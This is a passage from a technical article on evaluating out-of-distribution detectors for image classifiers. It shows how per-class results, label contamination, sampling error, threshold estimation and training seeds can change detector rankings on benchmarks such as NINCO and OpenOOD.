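| Shuttlecocks | 7.5 | 76.1 |
| Gramophones | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| Bottlenose dolphins | 36.0 | 92.0 |
| Cupcakes | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| Dreamfish | 63.0 | 11.0 |
| Mbira | 40.3 | 11.9 |
| High heels | 35.4 | 17.2 |
| Mean of all 64 classes | 41.1 | 41.5 |

The two detectors differ by about 22 points per class on average, but their means differ by only 0.4 points because the per-class differences go in both directions and nearly cancel. Even without sampling error, the gap between the means would be a poor guide to which detector suits a particular user.

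The order of the means also depends on single classes. If Bitterwolf and colleagues had found too few clean silverfish photographs and dropped the class, ViM would have ranked ahead of MaxLogit, with a mean of 40.7% against 41.5% over the remaining 63 classes. Leaving out any one of at least ten other classes, such as the gramophones or the shuttlecocks, would also have put ViM ahead.

ViM's score is Energy minus a penalty for the residual. On this network, Energy alone accepts 11% of the silverfish and 94% of the cupcakes, which is close to MaxLogit's results, so the penalty must account for most of the difference between ViM and MaxLogit. The cupcakes probably have unusually large residuals, which push them below the threshold, while the silverfish probably have smaller residuals than many ID images, so the penalty lowers their scores less.

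### An improvement that mostly misses the hard classes

A detector with a much lower mean false-positive rate can still be worse on some classes. On the pretrained ViT, replacing MSP with MaxLogit lowers the mean from 51.9% to 37.8%, but MaxLogit is worse than MSP on at least ten classes, including several of the hardest.

| FPR95 on ViT, % | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-toed amphiuma | 75.6 | 90.9 |
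| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | 68.0 | 88.0 |
| Chicken quesadilla | 86.0 | 95.0 |
| Cat-faced spider | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Marbled newt | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Glass of milk | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Shuttlecocks | 58.2 | 4.5 |

The last section singled out 17 hard classes, those on which Mahalanobis accepts more than half of the images with this ViT. MaxLogit's average false-positive rate on these classes is 75%, only slightly below MSP's 79%. On the other 47, MaxLogit averages 24%, compared with 42% for MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues observe the same pattern when they compare the two detectors' full distributions of rates, and conclude that MaxLogit has no advantage on hard test classes and that its better mean comes mainly from the easier ones.

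The reason may be the same property that makes MaxLogit better on average, which is that it ignores how softmax divides probability among similar classes. That division is useful when an OOD image resembles several training classes at once. For example, ImageNet has several newt and salamander classes, so an image of an amphiuma may produce a high top logit but only a modest top probability. MSP would then reject the image, while MaxLogit would accept it.

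Three NINCO classes are salamanders: the amphiuma, the marbled newt and one other species. On average, MSP wrongly accepts 81% of the images in these classes, and MaxLogit accepts 90%. On the other 61 classes, MaxLogit's mean false-positive rate is 15 points lower than MSP's, so salamanders would have to make up about 61% of the out-of-distribution inputs for MSP to be the better choice. That could happen in a survey of ponds but is unlikely in a general-purpose photo app. The mean therefore ranks these two detectors correctly for most users, although it overstates how well MaxLogit does on the hard classes.

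### Where the mean is a good guide

The mean is a better guide to the per-class results for Mahalanobis on the ViT. Mahalanobis has a mean false-positive rate of 27.5%, compared with 51.9% for MSP. It also does better on the 17 hard classes, averaging 72% to MSP's 79%, even though these are the classes on which Mahalanobis does worst, which biases the comparison against it. On the other 47 classes, it averages 11% and MSP 42%.

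Mahalanobis still does not dominate MSP, because it is worse on eight classes. On six of them (cat-faced spiders, donuts, spaghetti bolognese, waffles, doors and sky) the difference is six percentage points or less. On the other two, Mahalanobis has a false-positive rate of 79% against MSP's 68% for tree-kangaroos, and 80% against 46% for high heels. If the other classes kept equal weights, high heels would have to make up about 43% of the foreign inputs, as they might at an online shoe shop, before MSP had the lower mean false-positive rate.

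Bitterwolf and colleagues compare detectors using a curve that gives, for each rate $x$, the share of classes on which a detector's FPR is at most $x$. On the ViT, the curves of Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM lie above MSP's over the whole range. A detector whose curve is higher throughout has a lower mean and median FPR and fewer classes above any given limit, as long as all classes have equal weight.

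This relation is weaker than dominance because the curve does not show which class each rate belongs to. If a detector has rates of 10% on donuts and 50% on fur seals, swapping the two leaves its curve unchanged. The curve can confirm that a better mean does not come only from the easy classes, but a user with unusual inputs still needs the rate for each class.

The next table averages over related classes to show how much the ranking of detectors can change on the same ViT. Its middle column covers the seven dishes in NINCO and the glass of milk. ReAct, which the earlier tables did not include, caps unusually large feature values before computing Energy.

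| FPR95 on ViT, % | All 64 classes | 8 food and drink classes | 3 salamander classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 52.4 | 64.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2 | 61.5 | 65.7 |
| ViM | 32.6 | 47.2 | 76.3 |
| Energy | 36.9 | 58.3 | 91.8 |
| MaxLogit | 37.8 | 58.2 | 90.3 |
| ReAct | 38.5 | 49.9 | 94.3 |
| MSP | 51.9 | 68.0 | 80.5 |

Relative Mahalanobis is second of the seven overall and sixth on food and drink. ReAct is sixth overall, second on food and drink, and last on salamanders. Mahalanobis is first overall and on salamanders, and about five points behind ViM on food and drink, so choosing it by its mean would rarely be a serious mistake. The groups are small, and anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that favours almost any detector. But a company making an app for photographing meals has a good reason to look at the food and drink results in the middle column.

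Mahalanobis is also far from the best detector on some of its hardest classes. It accepts 69% of the spaghetti bolognese images, while ReAct accepts 22%. For high heels, the rates are 80% for Mahalanobis and 32% for Energy, and for glasses of milk, they are 82% for Mahalanobis and 46% for ViM. Among its ten hardest classes, Mahalanobis has the lowest rate of the eleven detectors only on chicken quesadillas. Some of this is expected, because choosing the best of eleven results for each class favours the alternatives, and so does choosing classes on which Mahalanobis does badly.

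### A different classifier changes the order too

The ranking of detectors can change from one classifier to another. Mahalanobis has a lower mean false-positive rate than MSP on only 15 of the 26 classifiers for which Bitterwolf and colleagues report both means. On an EfficientNet pretrained on a very large private image collection, its mean is 87.4%, compared with 63.2% for MSP. Relative Mahalanobis has a lower mean than MSP on 22 of the 26, although its mean is higher than plain Mahalanobis's on the ViT. A developer who has not yet chosen a classifier could therefore reasonably prefer Relative Mahalanobis.

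Pretraining alone can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On the ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Energy has a lower mean false-positive rate than MSP (43.3% versus 47.2%). On the version trained only on ImageNet-1K, Energy has the higher mean (89.1% versus 64.7%). The test classes are the same in both comparisons, so the change must come from the networks.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. For the ViT, ViM ranks first and relative Mahalanobis sixth on the older test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues compare with NINCO. On NINCO, Mahalanobis ranks first and relative Mahalanobis second. The older sets have different classes and also contain many mislabelled images, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these differences changes the ranking.

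### NINCO results since 2023

The 27.5% rate for Mahalanobis on the ViT dates from 2023, before Müller and Hein improved the method, and later work points to lower rates. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared 21 detectors, and the lowest FPR95 on its own images was 3.8 times the lowest on NINCO. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lowest rate on NINCO must have been below 27%, and it may have been far lower.

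Other recent figures are harder to compare. For example, *RankOOD* reports 39.4% on NINCO for a classifier with only 200 ID classes, so this figure is not comparable with results for all 1,000.

A detector can lower the mean on NINCO without getting better at rejecting hard classes such as donuts and fur seals. For Mahalanobis on the ViT, the 17 hard classes contribute 19.1 points of the 27.5% mean. A new detector that rejected every image in the other 47 classes and only matched Mahalanobis on the hard ones would lower the mean to 19.1%.

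### Reversals between pairs of datasets

Similar reversals occur outside NINCO, which is one benchmark with one set of ID classes. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and the OOD images came from seven collections. They used a ResNet-34 throughout and gave the detectors no OOD examples for tuning. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data. The table counts the pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

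| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No detector won on all 16 pairs, which is the basis for the paper's title. But winning on 14 of 16 is a strong record, and with all the training data, either ODIN or Mahalanobis would be a sensible default over MSP. The counts don't show the size of each win, and the 16 pairs are not independent trials because they share only three ID datasets.

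Cutting the training data produces a more striking reversal, with Mahalanobis going from beating ODIN on 12 pairs to beating it on 3. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate well. The reversal is smaller when both detectors can use OOD examples for tuning. Mahalanobis then beats ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data and on 6 with a tenth of it.

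Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets of points in a plane to show that such reversals need not come from software details. Each dataset has two ID classes that a straight line separates perfectly. One detector applies MSP to a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from all the ID points and from the boundary between the classes. The linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so every OOD point has a higher MSP than every ID point. The AUROC is 0% for MSP and 100% for the distance detector.

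In the second dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is least confident, and MSP reaches an AUROC of 100%. But a few stray ID training points lie right beside the OOD points, so their distances to the training data are small and the distance detector reaches only 32.5%. The classifiers underlying both detectors label the ID test points with 100% accuracy in both datasets, so ID accuracy would not help a user choose between the detectors.

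### Near and far groups in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues report average AUROCs separately for near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. For ImageNet-1K, they tested 19 methods that leave training unchanged, all on the same ResNet-50. The next table gives the results and ranks for seven of them. ASH removes many of the smaller feature values and adjusts the rest. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant fitted to ID data, then applies MSP.

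| Method | Near-OOD AUROC, % | Near rank | Far-OOD AUROC, % | Far rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 1 | 95.74 | 1 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 2 | 93.67 | 2 |
| Temperature scaling | 77.14 | 3 | 87.56 | 13 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 4 | 86.38 | 14 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 7 | 85.23 | 15 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 14 | 92.68 | 3 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 15 | 90.18 | 7 |

Temperature scaling and ViM both average 82.4% across the near-OOD and far-OOD results, but the choice between them still matters. Temperature scaling is five points better than ViM on near-OOD data and five points worse on far-OOD data.

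A reversal weight can also be calculated for AUROC, because the AUROC of a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs of its parts. MSP leads ViM by 3.9 points on the near group, and ViM leads MSP by 7.5 points on the far group. MSP, the older and simpler method, therefore has the higher average AUROC when near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, make up more than 65% of the weight.

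The top and bottom of the ranking are much more stable. ASH is first and ReAct second in both the near-OOD and far-OOD groups, and the same four methods fill the last four places in each. Because ASH leads in both groups, it stays first however the two are weighted. Zhang and colleagues also find that near-OOD and far-OOD results tend to rise together, which gives some support for using a single average to separate good methods from bad ones. The average is less reliable for the methods in the middle, where most of the large changes in rank occur. A method that leads in both groups also may not lead on every dataset or class within them.

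ASH's lead does not carry over to other ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ASH ranks 16th of 20 methods on near-OOD data, while KNN, which ranks 15th on ImageNet-1K, ranks first. ASH and ReAct also lose much of their advantage on transformer classifiers, where relative Mahalanobis does better. On the benchmark's leaderboard, plain Mahalanobis has a near-OOD AUROC of 55% with the ResNet-50 and 79% with a ViT. These results fit the pattern in NINCO, where Mahalanobis does best on the ViTs.

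### Grouping datasets by measured distance

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) looked for reversals in detector rankings across degrees of shift and types of classifier. They compared convolutional networks trained from scratch with a fine-tuned ViT. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet.

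A clustering algorithm divided the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups using distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. These include distances between whole datasets and distances to individual ID classes. The house-number dataset falls in the mid group when CIFAR-10 is ID and in the far group when Tiny ImageNet is ID, so the same test set can change groups when the training data changes.

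The ranking of the detectors depended on the task and the classifier. Scores based on output probabilities were best at recognising the classifier's mistakes on ID images. On convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the features did best under stronger shifts. On the ViT, two other scores were consistently competitive. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and the other score measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed description of them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned feature space largely determines how well a detector works.

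Their main metrics are two measures of the risk of accepting a wrong answer as the threshold varies, rather than FPR95 or AUROC. Both count misclassified ID images as failures, as well as accepted OOD images. A detector that is good at recognising ordinary misclassifications can therefore score well even if it is poor at detecting OOD images such as donuts, so the rankings do not transfer directly to FPR95.

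Their statistical method is more cautious than ranking by the mean. They rank the detectors in each setting, test whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and then identify groups of detectors that they cannot tell apart statistically. Several detectors can tie for first, which is more accurate than naming a single winner when small differences change sign from one dataset to the next.

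### When the best detector depends on the fault

Reversals also occur outside image classification. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The benchmark introduces nine kinds of fault a third of the way into each run, including sensor noise, delayed observations and a stuck engine control. The detectors score each moment, and AUROC compares the scores after the fault with scores from fault-free runs at the same moments.

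The PEDM detector has the highest mean AUROC, 0.874. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of a fault. A detector that uses statistics from a short window of the run is second, with 0.839, and one that estimates how common each state is in normal runs is third, with 0.730.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 |
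| Sensor dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 |
| Broken correlations between sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in observations | State density | 0.997 |
| Stuck engine control | State density | 0.919 |
| Changed dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradually changing dynamics | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Changed dynamics for one action only | PEDM | 0.636 |

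PEDM is the best detector for only four of the nine faults, and the state-density detector is the best for two, although its mean is 0.144 lower than PEDM's. An engineer who was mainly worried about a stuck engine control would have reason to choose the third-ranked detector.

But the best results for the nine faults average 0.893, only 0.019 above PEDM's mean. On the five faults where another detector is best, PEDM scores about 0.035 lower on average. So an engineer who did not know which fault to expect would lose little on average by choosing PEDM for its mean, even though the best detector varies by fault.

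## Wrong labels and small samples in per-class results

A test class can look hard because many of its images show in-distribution objects, or because it has few images and they happen to be difficult. Neither problem is visible in a table of false-positive rates.

### In-distribution objects in the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues randomly sampled about 400 images from each of the commonly used OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and searched every image for ID objects. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

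| Test set | Images with ID objects, % |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1 |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

With 400 images, these shares have a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so it is unclear whether Places or Species is worse. Both are clearly far worse than the plants.

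Sometimes a whole OOD class overlaps with an ID class. Places has a class called hayfield, and ImageNet has a class called hay. In other cases the label is correct but the picture also contains an ID object, such as a plate next to a table knife. Overlapping classes are especially misleading in per-class results. If a detector accepts nearly every hayfield image as ID, hayfield looks like a very hard OOD class, even though the detector is correctly recognising hay.

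Removing classes by name does not remove every image with an ID object. Wang and colleagues dropped four kinds of texture that match ImageNet classes, such as honeycombed and cobwebbed, but 20% of the remaining images still contained ID objects. Many of the striped textures, for instance, are photos of zebras.

People can disagree about whether a background object should make an image in-distribution. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges behind it. A user who wants to identify animals would probably prefer the detector to reject the image. But "orange" is a correct label for part of the picture, so counting acceptance as a plain failure would be odd.

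### How contamination changes the false-positive rate

Let $p$ be the share of contaminated images in a test set, $a$ the share of these that the detector accepts, and $f$ its true false-positive rate on the clean images. The measured rate is

$$\text{observed FPR} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose a detector rejects every clean image in Species and accepts 95% of the contaminated ones, which make up 57% of the images. Its false-positive rate on the clean images is 0%, but its measured rate on all the images is $0.57 \times 0.95$, or about 54%.

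Real detectors accept fewer than 95% of the contaminated images, probably because the ID objects in them are often small or partly hidden. The next table is calculated from the rates that Bitterwolf and colleagues published for Species before and after cleaning. The classifier is a pretrained ViT that takes smaller images than the version in the earlier tables.

| Species images accepted | MSP | Mahalanobis |
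|---|---|---|
| With ID objects (228) | 195 (86%) | 170 (75%) |
| Without ID objects (172) | 70 (41%) | 28 (16%) |
| All 400 | 265 (66%) | 198 (50%) |

For Mahalanobis, 170 of the 198 apparent false positives are images that contain an in-distribution object. Its actual false-positive rate is 16%, about a third of the measured rate.

Contamination also hides differences between detectors. If two detectors accept the same share of contaminated images, the gap between their measured rates is $1-p$ times the true gap. On Species, this would shrink the true gap of 24 points between MSP and Mahalanobis to 10.5 points. The measured gap is almost 17 points because Mahalanobis rejects 25 more of the contaminated images. Those rejections are mistakes, but they lower its measured false-positive rate and contribute 6 of the 17 points.

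For the same reason, a better classifier can have a higher false-positive rate. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The ViT identifies the pole, which is an ImageNet class, with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, and this counts as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 identifies nothing in the picture, so the image is rejected, which counts as correct.

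Suppose the stronger classifier accepts 90% of contaminated images and 30% of clean ones, while the weaker classifier accepts 60% of contaminated images and 45% of clean ones. If a fraction $p = 0.57$ of the images are contaminated, the measured false-positive rates are 64% for the stronger classifier and 54% for the weaker one. The weaker classifier therefore looks better by 10 points, although it is 15 points worse on the clean images.

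### Results after cleaning

With the same ViT, cleaning lowered the false-positive rate on Places from 59.5% to 39.9% for MSP and from 58.3% to 32.0% for Mahalanobis, so the gap between them grew from 1.2 points to 7.9.

A little contamination can matter when the true false-positive rate is very low. Only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images contained ID objects, but removing them cut Mahalanobis's false-positive rate from 2.0% to 0.5%, so most of its apparent errors on this test set were images that did contain ID objects.

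Cleaning changed the order of the detectors less than it changed their rates. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM were the best three on Species both before and after cleaning. On Places, relative Mahalanobis was slightly worse than MSP before cleaning (60.2% against 59.5%) and slightly better afterwards (37.9% against 39.9%). But the difference after cleaning is three images out of 153, so it is weak evidence of a real reversal.

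The cleaned samples also help explain why, with the larger-image ViT, methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older test sets. Averaged over the cleaned samples of older sets, Mahalanobis and ViM tie at 22.4%, and relative Mahalanobis rises from sixth place to third, at 25.5%. Cleaning alone seems to move the ranking most of the way towards NINCO's, although the averages before and after cleaning may not cover exactly the same datasets.

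Contamination does not explain every change. When Bitterwolf and colleagues compared classifiers using MSP, ViTs pretrained with CLIP were best on the older sets and a ConvNeXt was best on NINCO. One of the CLIP ViTs is still ahead of the ConvNeXt on the cleaned samples, at 37.3% against 38.6%, so the difference between the test classes is the more likely cause here.

Some contaminated sets are still in use. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives SSB-hard the same weight as NINCO in its near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K. If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images contain ID objects and a detector accepts 80% of those images, its measured false-positive rate is at least 33% on SSB-hard and at least about 17% averaged over the two sets. These figures assume that ID is the positive class. The benchmark's version of SSB-hard has slightly fewer categories than the original, so its contaminated share may differ.

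### Sampling error in one class

Even with perfect labels, a rate measured on 100 donut photographs is only an estimate of the rate on donut photographs in general. If the true rate is $f$ and the $n$ images are independent, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for NINCO's smallest class, a class of 100 images and the largest class:

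| True FPR | 31 images | 100 images | 176 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Several photographs of the same animal or by the same photographer would resemble one another, and the error would then be larger.

The formula agrees well with an experiment in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023). The researchers drew 10,000 house-number images at random from a collection of 72,000 and repeated this 100 times with the same classifier. A nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 averaged 53.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.50 points, or 0.46 after correcting for the limited size of the collection.

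When a class's measured rate is 0%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The Wilson interval, a common confidence interval for proportions, avoids this. Mahalanobis on the larger-image ViT rejects all 56 gramophones in NINCO, and the 95% Wilson interval for its false-positive rate on them is 0% to 6%. It accepts 84 of 100 donuts, which gives an interval of 76% to 90%, and 19 of 31 Horse Hoof clams, which gives a wider interval of 44% to 76%.

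### Sampling error in the mean

Averaging over classes cancels most of this error. The standard error of a mean over $K$ classes is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k}}$$

For Mahalanobis on the ViT, this is about half a percentage point, so the 27.5% mean is accurate to within roughly one percentage point for these 64 classes.

Researchers normally test detectors on the same images, so the standard error of the difference between two detectors depends on how often they disagree. If the detectors were tested on separate sets of images, each would have a standard error of about half a point, and the difference would have a standard error of 0.7 points. The gap between MaxLogit and ViM on the ConvNeXt is smaller than that, at 0.4 points.

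On the ViT, Mahalanobis accepts 84 of the 100 donut images and MaxLogit accepts 79. If the 79 are all among the 84, the detectors disagree on only five images, and the standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.2 points. At the other extreme, Mahalanobis could accept 21 images that MaxLogit rejects, while MaxLogit accepts 16 that Mahalanobis rejects. The standard error would then be 6.1 points. In general, if one detector alone accepts $b$ of the $n$ images and the other alone accepts $c$, the standard error is

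$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The two accepted shares, 84% and 79%, do not determine $b$ and $c$, so a reader needs the decisions on individual images to know whether the difference is likely to be real.

### Error from the choice of classes

The half-point error applies only to the 64 classes in NINCO. The uncertainty about how the detector performs on unfamiliar objects in general is much larger, because a different set of 64 classes would have given a different mean.

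If the classes were a random sample from some large population, the standard error of the mean would be the standard deviation across classes divided by $\sqrt{K}$. With 64 classes and a standard deviation of 30 points, this is about 4 points. Sampling noise within classes adds very little to the standard deviation across classes. For Mahalanobis on the ViT, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 29 points, which would be about 28.8 without the noise.

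Collecting more photographs of the same classes would therefore hardly help. Even with a million photographs of each class, the error from the choice of classes would be almost 4 points. Halving it would take about 256 classes.

The calculation is only a rough guide because NINCO's classes are not a random sample. Selecting classes for their difficulty would raise the mean, and the standard error does not measure this bias.

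Comparing detectors on the same classes removes much of the error, just as comparing them on the same images does. On the ViT, the mean false-positive rate is 3.7 points higher for relative Mahalanobis than for plain Mahalanobis. If each mean came from its own random set of 64 classes, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. But mostly the same classes are hard for both detectors, and the per-class differences have a standard deviation of only about 10 points. This gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so plain Mahalanobis would probably keep its lead with this classifier on another set of similar classes.

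Pairing helps less when the detectors fail on different classes. MaxLogit and ViM differ by about 22 points per class on the ConvNeXt, so the standard error of the difference between their means is at least 2.7 points.

### The highest of 64 rates

Picking out the worst class after seeing the results exaggerates how bad it is. If all 64 classes had an underlying false-positive rate of 50% and 100 images each, the highest measured rate would still average about 62% by chance. Small classes are also more likely than large ones to rank highest or lowest, because their measured rates are noisier.

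In NINCO, the differences between classes are much larger than the noise, so noise mostly doesn't explain why the hardest classes are hard. Mahalanobis on the ViT accepts 89 of the 91 fur seal images, with a Wilson interval of 92% to 99%. The order within the top ten is much less certain. Donuts at 84%, marbled newts at 82% and tree-kangaroos at 79% could easily change order on a new set of photographs. A detector's worst class on one set of images will also tend to have a lower false-positive rate on another, which matters when reporting a worst-class rate.

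### Error in the threshold

The calculations so far treat the threshold as exact. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) describes intervals at one given threshold as the simplest type of inference about a ROC curve. Inference about FPR95 is more complicated because the threshold is estimated from a sample of ID images, and another sample would give a slightly different threshold.

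If $m$ ID images set the threshold, the true TPR at that threshold has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / m}$. The resulting standard error in the FPR is about this value multiplied by the change in FPR per point of TPR at that threshold. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, this multiplier is largest, at 3.9, for a class with an FPR of 50%.

| ID images | Standard error of TPR, points | Resulting error at an FPR of 50%, points |
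|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 45,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The threshold error is small with the 45,000 ID images in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, but with only a few hundred ID images it can exceed the error from the OOD images. All test classes share the threshold, so an error in it shifts their false-positive rates in the same direction, and averaging over 64 classes does not cancel it.

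Biometric researchers face the same problem when they report how often a system wrongly rejects a genuine match at a fixed rate of false matches. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes a way to build an interval for one error rate at a fixed value of the other. Applied to FPR95, it has three steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the TPR.
2. Find the thresholds that give the lower and upper ends of that interval.
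3. Compute a confidence interval for the FPR at each of these thresholds, and take the lowest and highest values from the two.

Suppose a detector's threshold is set on 1,000 ID images and the detector accepts 36 of 100 OOD images. If the threshold is treated as exact, the Wilson interval for the FPR is 27% to 46%. The interval for the TPR is 93.5% to 96.2%. If the detector accepts 31 OOD images at the threshold for a TPR of 93.5% and 41 at the threshold for 96.2%, the combined interval for the FPR is 23% to 51%. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* acknowledges that this method tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

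Another option is the bootstrap, which resamples the ID and OOD images many times and recomputes the threshold and the FPR each time. *pROC*, a paper on software for ROC analysis, gives a medical example in which the interval for sensitivity is 26.0% to 54.0% at a particular threshold and 32.8% to 68.8% at a fixed specificity of 90%. A user who has already fixed a threshold needs the first kind of interval, while a published FPR95 needs the second because it holds the TPR fixed. One can also fit a smooth curve to the scores and derive the interval from the fitted model. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, do this for tests in which a reader or program marks suspected findings.

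### Differences between training runs

These errors concern one trained classifier. Retraining it with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights, gives almost the same accuracy but sometimes a very different FPR95.

Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy stayed close to 93%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. They report the share of OOD images rejected at a TPR of 95%, which the next table converts to FPR95. The range is the highest of the ten rates minus the lowest.

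| Detector | House numbers: mean, % | Standard deviation | Range | CIFAR-100: mean, % | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 71.4 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| MaxLogit | 76.8 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 59.8 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Energy | 77.3 | 3.2 | 10.7 | 59.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.7 | 10.9 | 39.8 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| KNN | 80.7 | 19.2 | 46.7 | 89.3 | 3.2 | 11.4 |

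On house numbers, KNN's false-positive rate varied by 47 points between seeds. KNN had the best AUROC of the seven detectors with one seed and the worst with another. The results on CIFAR-100 were much more stable, and Energy and MaxLogit were the top two detectors with every seed.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining leaves the boundaries between classes nearly unchanged but rearranges the features, which would affect feature-based detectors such as KNN and Mahalanobis most. Their other experiments fit this explanation less well, because they show that detectors that use the network's outputs can also vary widely. When they trained a classifier of news articles with eight different seeds, MSP's AUROC varied by 36 points and Mahalanobis's by only 8. When they changed which CIFAR-100 images were used for training and which for testing, MaxLogit's FPR95 on house numbers varied by 62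 points, more than any feature-based detector's.

Small differences in the network's design had similar effects. With three public versions of ResNet, all between 93% and 95% accurate on CIFAR-10, MaxLogit's FPR95 on house numbers was 60%, 81% and 81%. A paper that names only "ResNet" may therefore leave out a detail that changes FPR95 by about 20 points.

Averaging over several runs reduces this error, but slowly. A standard deviation of 10.9 points, as for Mahalanobis on house numbers, gives a standard error of 6.3 points after three runs and 3.4 after ten. The variation is sometimes much smaller. For the *RankOOD* classifiers trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the standard deviation on NINCO was about one point over three runs.

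The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. A company evaluating a classifier it has already trained can test just that one, but a researcher who claims that one detection method is better than another needs several training runs. Bitterwolf and colleagues used one published set of weights for each classifier, so their per-class rates describe those particular networks. Retraining the same ViT might change its rate on gramophones or high heels, but their results can't be used to estimate by how much.

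## Ways to report results without losing the classes

The next table summarises the NINCO results of five detectors on the pretrained ViT in nine ways. All rows except the last come from each detector's 64 per-class rates, which Bitterwolf and colleagues published.

| | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | MaxLogit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean FPR, % | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 51.9 |
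| Classes at or below 10% | 29 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Classes at or below 50% | 47 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 30 |
| Median class, % | 14.8 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 29.0 | 53.0 |
| 90th percentile, % | 79.0 | 83.0 | 77.4 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Worst class, % | 97.8 | 96.7 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Classes won outright | 17 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Average rank | 2.01 | 2.48 | 2.84 | 3.27 | 4.41 |
| Synthetic tests failed, of 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

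The 90th percentile is the 58th of the 64 rates in ascending order. A detector wins a class outright if its rate there is lower than those of the other four detectors. Ranks within a class run from 1 for the lowest rate to 5 for the highest, and tied detectors each get the average of the ranks they would occupy.

The median, the wins and the average rank put the five detectors in the same order as the mean, but the rows about hard classes and the last row do not.

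### The cumulative curve

The curve that Bitterwolf and colleagues use to compare detectors is, in symbols,

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : \text{FPR}_k \le x\}$$

A curve closer to the top left corner is better. The area above the curve equals the mean FPR, because each class adds $1/K$ to the height of that area until $x$ reaches the class's rate:

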